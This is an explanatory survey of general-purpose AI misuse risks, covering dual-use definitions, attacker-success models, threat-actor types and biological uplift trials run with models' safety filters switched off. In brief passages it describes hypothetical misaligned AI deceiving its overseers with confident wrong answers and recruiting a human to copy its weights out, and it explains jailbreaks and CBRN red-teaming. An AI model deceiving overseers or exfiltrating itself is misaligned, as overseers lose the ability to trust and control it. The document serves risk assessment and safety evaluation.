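# Security risks of general-purpose AI: misuse, dual use and the safeguards against them

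## General-purpose AI and the two meanings of dual use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". One such system can summarise a medical paper, fix a fault in a computer program and translate a contract, whereas earlier AI products typically did one job each. The report's definition covers chatbots and image generators. It also covers some models that predict the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt those models to many different problems.

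General-purpose AI creates security risks because it is also useful to people who want to cause harm. People who want to defraud a pensioner, break into a hospital's network or make a weapon can get the text, code and technical advice they need from the same systems as everybody else. Misuse is the usual term for a person or organisation deliberately using an AI system to cause harm.

### Training, weights, refusals and agents

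Developers train a model rather than writing its abilities by hand. They build a layered network of simple processing units, feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units when the output is wrong. The initial round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The connection strengths are numbers called the model's weights. The weights cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight.

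Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by having people rate its outputs and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety strategy of the AI company Google DeepMind, describes this as the stage at which developers can teach a model not to fulfil harmful requests. Declining such a request, known as a refusal, is a learned behaviour that leaves the model's underlying ability intact, so users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the refusal.

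A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. Developers combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, to make a system that people can use. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human oversight, using tools its developers give it, such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer. This matters greatly for misuse because an agent can attempt the steps of an attack that a chatbot can only describe.

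### Why generality matters for security

A developer that sells a model to students, hospitals and software firms sells the same model to anyone else who signs up. Bengio and colleagues put the number of users at almost a billion by early 2026. With that many users, the developer knows very little about most of them.

The dangerous abilities of a general-purpose model often can't be separated from its useful ones, which makes it hard to sell everyone a harmless version. A model that writes working code can also write malware, and one that summarises scientific literature can help somebody plan an attack. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that hunts for unknown flaws in software, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but an attacker could use the same kind of search to find ways into a system. Researchers have tried to delete particular abilities from trained models, which is called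 "unlearning", but Shah and colleagues judge that this has so far been hard to achieve and may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Developers therefore mostly try to control how people use an ability they cannot remove. This is also hard, because a request to find the flaws in a piece of software may read the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker.

### Civil and military, beneficial and harmful

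Technologies with this property have the name "dual use", and the term has two meanings that writers on AI often run together.

The older meaning of "dual use" belongs to export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the US export regulations, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as terrorism, military or weapons of mass destruction applications. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises the European Union's definition, which covers items, including software and technology, that serve both civil and military purposes. The EU control list runs from nuclear materials to lasers and computers. Exporters of listed items need an authorisation and must tell the authorities where the item is going and who will use it.

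Advanced AI chips are a current example. Data centres buy them for ordinary commercial computing, and the US government restricts their export on national-security grounds. Controls on shipping the chips still let companies in restricted countries rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same chip may or may not need a licence under this rule, depending on who the data centre's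 customers are.

Biologists came to use the term more broadly. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, describes a "dual use dilemma" in which the techniques that serve medicine can also serve bioterrorism. In its best-known case, researchers in Australia altered mousepox, a virus harmless to people, to control pests by making wild mice infertile. The altered virus proved unexpectedly deadly, killing even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the published paper would guide terrorists towards a smallpox that vaccines could not stop, and some thought the journal should have cut the methods or rejected the paper. The committee disagreed, because little of the technical content was new and publication had warned other scientists of a danger they could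 now prepare for.

The mousepox story made people worry about knowledge, even though nobody in it had a military purpose or any ill intent and no item crossed a border. The committee thought it futile to lock up biological materials and know-how as states lock up fissile material, so it looked to scientists' own institutions instead. The National Research Council recommended that seven kinds of "experiments of concern" require approval from the biosafety committees already at work in some 400 US institutions before they go ahead.

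The wider sense of dual use fits general-purpose AI better, since a model that writes persuasive fraud letters can do harm despite having little or no military use. But "usable for good or ill" describes nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crime although nobody blames their makers. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. That seems a sensible threshold, and general-purpose AI meets it more easily than a knife does because one piece of software can run in as many copies as there are computers to run it.

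Grinbaum and Adomaitis also propose that the life-science review system, with its seven categories suitably reworded, should govern research on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The analogy is weaker here, because a review committee can ask what an experiment is for, but a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves stress that generality makes the risks of these models far less predictable than those of other digital systems, and that current tests will not anticipate some misuses. If so, a single review before the work begins will miss a good deal, and someone has to keep checking for risks after release.

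### Misuse and the other ways AI can cause harm

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas by cause, because each area needs different remedies.

In misuse the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly (in a very broad sense) causes harm that its developer did not intend. An example is a system that gives its overseers a confident, convincing answer even though it has information that the answer is wrong. Mistakes involve no adversary, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so correcting any single one of them would not have prevented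 the harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, mention armed forces that move towards autonomous weapons because each fears that its opponents will.

Ordinary testing does much to prevent mistakes, while structural risks often require new norms or institutions that no single company can supply. Safeguards against misuse aim to keep hostile people from getting enough access to a dangerous ability. They include security for the weights, refusals, monitoring of use and limits on who may log in. Shah and colleagues do not claim that these areas cover every risk or are separate. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help copy its weights out of the company.

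Their definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent. This is reasonable enough for a company planning its own precautions, but it leaves out developers who intend harm and governments that coerce developers. A general account of misuse needs to include both.

### The tension between alignment and misuse

Most research against misalignment tries to make AI systems do what people want, which researchers call alignment. But a model that reliably obeys its users will also obey those who are malicious.

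Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the problem for AGI, a hypothetical future AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work, and suggest that a milder form of it might hold for present systems. An operator cannot count on an unaligned system to carry out every step of a long harmful plan, so alignment gives a would-be tyrant the reliability they need. Friederich (2023) went further by defining fully aligned AGI as AGI that tries to do whatever its operators want. On this view, failing to align AGI risks the loss of human control over AI, while succeeding gives enormous power to whoever directs it.

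Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that aligned AI can be misused but deny that this danger follows from the concept of alignment. The risk depends on whose goals the system shares. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, no one is excluded who could become a victim. Alignment can also be static, so that the system matches its operators' current goals and does not follow when those goals change. This makes it less useful for a long scheme, although it may become misaligned later. Developers could also build systems whose goals have a natural end. Such systems have less reason to seek power, and this approach does not require them to obey any particular person.

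Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less hopeful when they turn from concepts to current techniques. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a dangerous answer more useful to the person who asked for it. Harmlessness makes the model less likely to give such an answer, but a tiny amount of further training can overwrite it. The techniques also work for any goal. They quote the inventors of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model supplies the feedback for training, as conceding that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". An inclusive choice of goals therefore protects people only as long as nobody else can retrain the model. They see robustness research as an exception. It tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs, and it offers no comparably direct route to misuse because it does not steer the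 model towards new goals.

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "aligned". A chatbot that refuses to help a poisoner is aligned with its developer or the public rather than with its user, and this is roughly how companies now train their products. The trade-off also seems to matter most for long, complicated schemes, because a model needs very little alignment to write one good letter for a swindler.

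### What researchers expected in 2018

Concern about AI misuse predates chatbots. Specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford in February 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented their conclusions a year later and looked about five years ahead. It describes AI as dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". For example, a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

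They expected AI to expand existing threats, and their main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract money or information. Criminals had to choose between sending generic messages in vast numbers, which seldom work, and researching and writing a message for one victim, which works better but takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, more people can run tailored attacks, more often, against victims who were previously not worth the effort. Anonymity and distance from the victim might also make attackers more willing to act.

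They also expected new threats. Some would involve feats beyond human ability, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in AI itself. For example, altering a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software misread it. Finally, they thought the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

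Of the 2018 forecasts, those about digital crime have held up best. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, find that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues regard AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Most of this is an expansion of existing crimes with help from AI. The political forecasts had come only partly true by then. In experiments, AI-written text changed people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but documented cases of real-world manipulation were not yet widespread. Attacks with drones and robots, which make up a third of the 2018 analysis, are not among the kinds of malicious use that Bengio and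 colleagues review.

The 2018 scenarios mostly feature special-purpose tools, such as a hacking program that uses neural networks to find weak points and a cleaning robot with a bomb inside. The general-purpose models that followed can each help with many kinds of attack, including biological attacks, which the 2018 executive summary does not mention. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

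## How AI help changes an attacker's chance of success

An AI model that helps someone with one difficult task may do little to make an attack more likely, because most serious attacks involve several difficult tasks and somebody willing to attempt them. Risk analysts therefore split the expected harm from a type of attack into factors that they can estimate separately:

expected harm per year = number of potential attackers × chance that each tries that year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

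Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. It counts attempts per attacker per year instead of the chance of trying, since a criminal can attack many times. AI can affect any of the factors, by making attacks succeed more often, letting attackers launch more of them, or bringing larger and better-defended victims within reach. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change as AI scored higher on standard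 hacking tests, and language models simulating experts did the same on a larger scale. In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it, and no single factor drove the increase across all of them. These estimates are structured guesses, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. But if they are even roughly right, a test that measures only success rates will miss a good part of the harm.

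### A chain of necessary steps

When an attacker has to complete several steps in order, every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls this an AND-gate.

The following table uses invented numbers for an attack with five steps, each of which the attacker has a 0.3 chance of completing. The last column adds a sixth step, which the attacker has a 0.01 chance of completing with or without AI.

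| Invented case | Chance of success, five steps | Chance of success with the sixth step |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: 0.3 at each of the five steps | 0.24% | 0.0024% (about 1 in 41,000) |
| AI doubles two steps, to 0.6 | 0.97% | 0.0097% (about 1 in 10,300) |
| AI multiplies all five by 1.5, to 0.45 | 1.8% | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,400) |
| AI makes all five certain | 100% | 1% |

If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, doubling the chance of success at two of them multiplies the overall chance by four, while multiplying it by a more modest 1.5 at all five multiplies the overall chance by 7.6. This is one reason to worry about general-purpose AI in particular, since it can help a little with almost everything.

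As long as the sixth step stays hard, the attacker succeeds at most one time in a hundred, however good AI becomes at the other five. But the relative increases are the same as before, fourfold and 7.6-fold. So AI can make the attacker almost eight times as likely to succeed, even though each attempt will still almost certainly fail. Which of these facts matters more depends on the rest of the formula. With 10,000 attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.24 to 1.8, which is alarming if each success would be a catastrophe.

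### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact chance of completing every step if each one is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Analysts seldom have such figures and tend to have averages over a mixed group of people instead. Someone who completes one hard step is probably better than average at the next. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyberattack model uses the same step probabilities for every type of attacker and ignores correlation between stages.

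Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can greatly underestimate a group's true success rate. In an invented example, a quarter of attackers have a 0.9 chance of success at each of five required steps, and the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.3, so multiplying the averages gives 0.24%. The group's true success rate is 14.8%, about sixty times higher, and almost all the successes come from the skilled quarter.

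The simple product is also wrong when an attacker has more than one route. An intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and only one has to work. Two independent routes with a 0.3 chance each give a combined chance of 0.51. AI can therefore raise the risk by opening a new route, even if it doesn't improve the existing ones.

Attackers can also retry a step after failing. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, three tries give a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the would-be biological attackers who would put in a month's effort, about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If so, AI that helps only the most patient novices will not change the overall success rate much. A larger change would require helping people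 who would otherwise give up after a few months.

### Uplift, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the other means available, usually the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that one model or release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Both depend on the baseline used for comparison.

Suppose that 1% of novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 3% with last year's AI model, 3.5% with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 4% with a new model (these figures are invented). The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the search engine, but raises it by only a third compared with last year's model and by a seventh compared with the open-weight one. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights has some reason to use the comparison with the open-weight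 model, because anyone could still use that model if the company withheld its own.

Small increases in an attacker's success rate compound. If each of five successive releases raises the rate by a fifth over the one before, every developer can say that its own model changed little, but together the releases multiply the rate by about 2.5. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, shows the total increase.

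Developers have not agreed on one baseline. Many set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compare the thresholds for cyberattacks and find that Google DeepMind's 2025 policy is based on the additional expected harm relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns what the model can do and specifies no comparison. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

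The harm added by a given percentage increase in attacks' success also depends on how much harm already exists. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. A 1% increase in losses would add $5 billion using the global estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure.

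Finally, two studies may assume different attackers. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that without a shared description of the attacker, each study measures AI's effect against a different baseline.

### Types of attacker

Zhang looked at how the published safety policies of twelve AI developers describe potential attackers. The policy from the company Magic is unusually precise. It specifies a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other policies use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and a few don't describe an attacker.

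Zhang instead proposes rating every threat actor on six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. In one example, a radicalised microbiology graduate works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. In another, a criminal group of five has good AI skills, rented infrastructure and at least $50,000, but knows little about its targets and wants results within a week. The microbiologist already has the relevant knowledge and would gain most from help with planning, whereas the criminals need knowledge of their targets. A good test of a model's danger would therefore be different for each, even though a policy might call both "moderately capable".

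These attributes measure attackers' capability but not their intent, which the table below adds. The table's budgets are Righetti's ranges for biological attackers, and many cybercriminals operate on much smaller budgets.

| Threat actor | Intent | Skill | Resources | Likely use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Grievance or ideology; very few ever try | At most an undergraduate degree | $10,000 to $1 million and a home set-up | Supplying missing knowledge and coaching |
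| Trained individual | Similar motives | A relevant doctorate | The same money, perhaps a university laboratory | Filling particular gaps, planning |
| Organised group | Profit, or a shared ideology | Up to tens of specialists | $1 million to $100 million | Doing more work with fewer people |
| State | Military or political advantage | World-class teams | $100 million to $10 billion | Speed, scale and new methods |

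Money and organisation do not guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked with the nerve gas sarin in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to an estimate Righetti cites. It turned to sarin after failing to make biological weapons.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers should worry AI developers most. The case for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt a biological attack. Another 20 million have the money and a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million have the money but neither qualification. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to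 technical difficulty and predicts that plenty of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. On this view, most of the danger comes from poorly resourced people, and safeguards should aim to keep the means away from them.

AI may make experts dangerous before novices, because experts need less help. A model has to be very good to take a beginner through a whole chain of steps, but a much weaker one may supply the single piece that a specialist lacks. A developer that tests its models only on novices may therefore detect this risk late.

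*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a series of steps, each of which powerful attackers are more likely to complete than weak ones. It also assumes that powerful attackers are rare and weak ones are common. If an attack happens in this model, the attacker is probably powerful, because a small advantage at each step compounds. With fewer steps, the advantage compounds less, and weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source because there are more of them.

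The same effect appears in a simple example, again with invented numbers, in which one expert has a 0.9 chance of success at each step of an attack and each of a hundred novices has a 0.3 chance. If the attack has five steps and everyone tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.59 for the expert and 0.24 for all the novices together. With three steps, it is 0.73 for the expert and 2.7 for the novices. AI could also put the novices ahead without removing any steps, since raising their chance from 0.3 to 0.45 at each of the five steps gives them 1.8 expected successes.

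Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on every attacker. Building on this, Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that for a new organism capable of global catastrophe, finding out how it would spread in the real world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that AI cannot calculate the answer because the data do not exist. If so, only highly resourced attackers who intend harm could succeed. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, implying that they attribute most of the danger to the weak majority of attackers, but their conclusion is closer to Montague's. The argument is theoretical because empirical data are lacking, and it concerns only novel agents with very high consequences, so it has little bearing on smaller attacks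 or most cybercrime.

Righetti's estimates suggest that both sides could be right at different times. They cover individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti estimates that, without AI help, 20% of people with biology doctorates could make a known virus in a laboratory, compared with 1% of science graduates and 0.1% of everyone else. Righetti also estimates that people with biology doctorates are ten times as likely as science graduates to try in a given year. When the central estimates are multiplied together, people with biology doctorates account for roughly three-quarters of the risk.

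Righetti then imagines a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan. The shares rise to 40%, 11% and 1%, and the two less-trained groups become twice as likely to try because they have a better chance of success. The risk from people with doctorates doubles, but the risk from graduates grows about twentyfold, so people with doctorates now account for only about a fifth of the total. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

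These numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the second probability is 0.15% to 13%, and the number of people who would ever try is among the least certain inputs. Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The order of events seems more trustworthy than the figures. In the model, trained people account for most of the risk while the task is hard, and the much larger untrained population overtakes them if AI makes it easy enough. This order may not apply to computer crime, where Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently favours either low-level or high-level attackers.

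### Average improvement and crossing a threshold

The risk formula uses the share of attempts that succeed, but many experiments report how much AI improves people's average score. Suppose a hundred people write attack plans that would each score 3 out of 10 without AI, and only a plan scoring 8 or more would work. One AI model lifts everybody to 5, which raises the average by 2 points but produces no workable plans. Another lifts five people to 9 and does nothing for the other ninety-five, which raises the average by only 0.3 points but produces five workable plans.

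An evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as a worrying result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, applied them to an unreleased model in a study with 527 non-experts. Some participants planned an attack using only the internet, some used the model from the start, and some planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

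Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality improves by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its range. The improvement has to appear both in plans written from scratch with the model and in plans revised with it. A separate criterion is met if at least 10% of the model-assisted plans show expert-level instruction. All four fields met this criterion, with shares from 19% to 69%, but only the radiological field showed material uplift. A field can meet the expert-level criterion without showing material uplift because the criterion covers only plans made with the model, while material uplift is measured against what people achieved with the internet. Amazon added safeguards in the radiological field, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

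Requiring a large effect in two comparisons guards against false alarms, which are likely when researchers test many measures at once. It also means a model can help and still fall short of the threshold. The operational aspects of chemical plans, for example, improved when participants revised them with the model, but not by enough to meet the threshold.

The test for material uplift still compares averages, so it would miss the hypothetical model that made five bad plans in a hundred workable. Righetti's proposed threshold for laboratory help is based on how many people succeed, and AI crosses it by enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the work. That measure is closer to the quantity used in the risk formula, although five successes in a hundred would still fall below the threshold.

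## Biological and chemical weapons: what the trials show

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless substitutes to estimate how much AI would help. They give AI models exam questions, hire specialists to play the attacker, or have people attempt a task with and without AI.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers can run cheaply on every new model. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests unreleased models, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61%, against 21.6% for the experts. SecureBio ran the test with the service's biological filters off and left out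 questions the model refused, so ordinary users would get less help than the score suggests.

Benchmarks test a model without its user. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. An essay published by the AI evaluation organisation METR adds that benchmarks were most useful when models did worse than experts, because a low score helped to rule out danger. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous.

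In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. This method suits questions that have no answer key, such as whether a model can think of new threats. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version without safeguards and told them to use simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the experts' verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas, so outsiders cannot check the verdict. This kind of red-teaming also has no comparison group, which makes it hard to tell what the model added.

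Human trials have a comparison group and come closest to measuring uplift, but they are slow and expensive. The largest laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was under way.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the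 programs that sort requests and answers into harmful and acceptable.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their own materials, and could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks served as a proxy for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

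Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks in the trial. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. AI users got further through the procedures too, with a larger share of them completing the step in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

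Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce the likelihood of success or multiply it by more than two and a half, although the estimated probability of some gain is about 85%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

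With only nine completions, the trial cannot show much about AI's relative effect on finishing the whole sequence. The 95% interval for that comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that AI had no effect.

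The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Given four successes among 77 people, the true rate for similar novices in the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 13%. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. So the trial rules out the idea that mid-2025 models could help a quarter of such novices complete the core tasks in eight weeks. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. But the trial cannot exclude a rise from 6% to 12%, which could matter if many people made the attempt.

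Real attackers would face some difficulties that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and learn to use AI better. Two-fifths of the AI group, for example, never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case.

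### Wrong advice or missing skill

Novices with AI may fail because they lack manual practice or because the AI's advice is wrong. Researchers at SecureBio and the policy institute RAND tried to separate these causes by reading the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) concentrate on the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right components and a suitable method of joining them, a decision that needs no manual skill.

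In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, and only 12 made the required product. These figures overstate how many people failed at the lab work, because many of the 56 had ordered wrong components along with the correct ones and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person did in their last recorded attempt, and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of the 56 who requested the correct materials (21%).

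Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. Bad planning therefore explains more of the failures than bad handiwork, though the second group is not small. Some of the bad plans may have come from poorly worded questions. But Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, and that AI users placed their first orders sooner but did not get them right more often.

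If all 60 people had found a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because Active Site randomly assigned people to AI or the internet, not to good or bad plans. The 29 who found a workable plan were probably more careful or more persistent than the rest, and those qualities also help with lab work. However, some of the 29 may have found the right plan late and run out of time, which would bias the estimate downwards. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%".

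They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible for the planning stage, but better plans would not have helped the 17 who already had one.

### When the work is on a computer

AI helps novices far more when the task involves no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems and used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, again mostly from the first half of 2025.

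The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts using the internet. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

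The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% on its own, while novices using AI scored 25%. Active Site's participants also seem to have got less help from the models than was available. Both studies therefore suggest that using AI well is a skill in itself, and this part of the barrier could shrink with practice or better software.

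AI did not improve results on one long virology design exercise. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of AI's value lies in finding the relevant knowledge. But the exercise is weak evidence for this, because part of its instructions was accidentally missing and some models refused to help. Most of the short questions also went to only ten people, who took turns working with and without AI.

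*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, five with AI and five using the internet without AI. Three of the AI group succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three of the internet group had succeeded after second attempts.

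In the pilot, observers saw an early version with speech and video repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based model used in the main study seemed to avoid this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Many specialists would expect this gap between computer and laboratory results, because they hold that biological work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In their view, a novice with perfect instructions would still contaminate samples and misjudge whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

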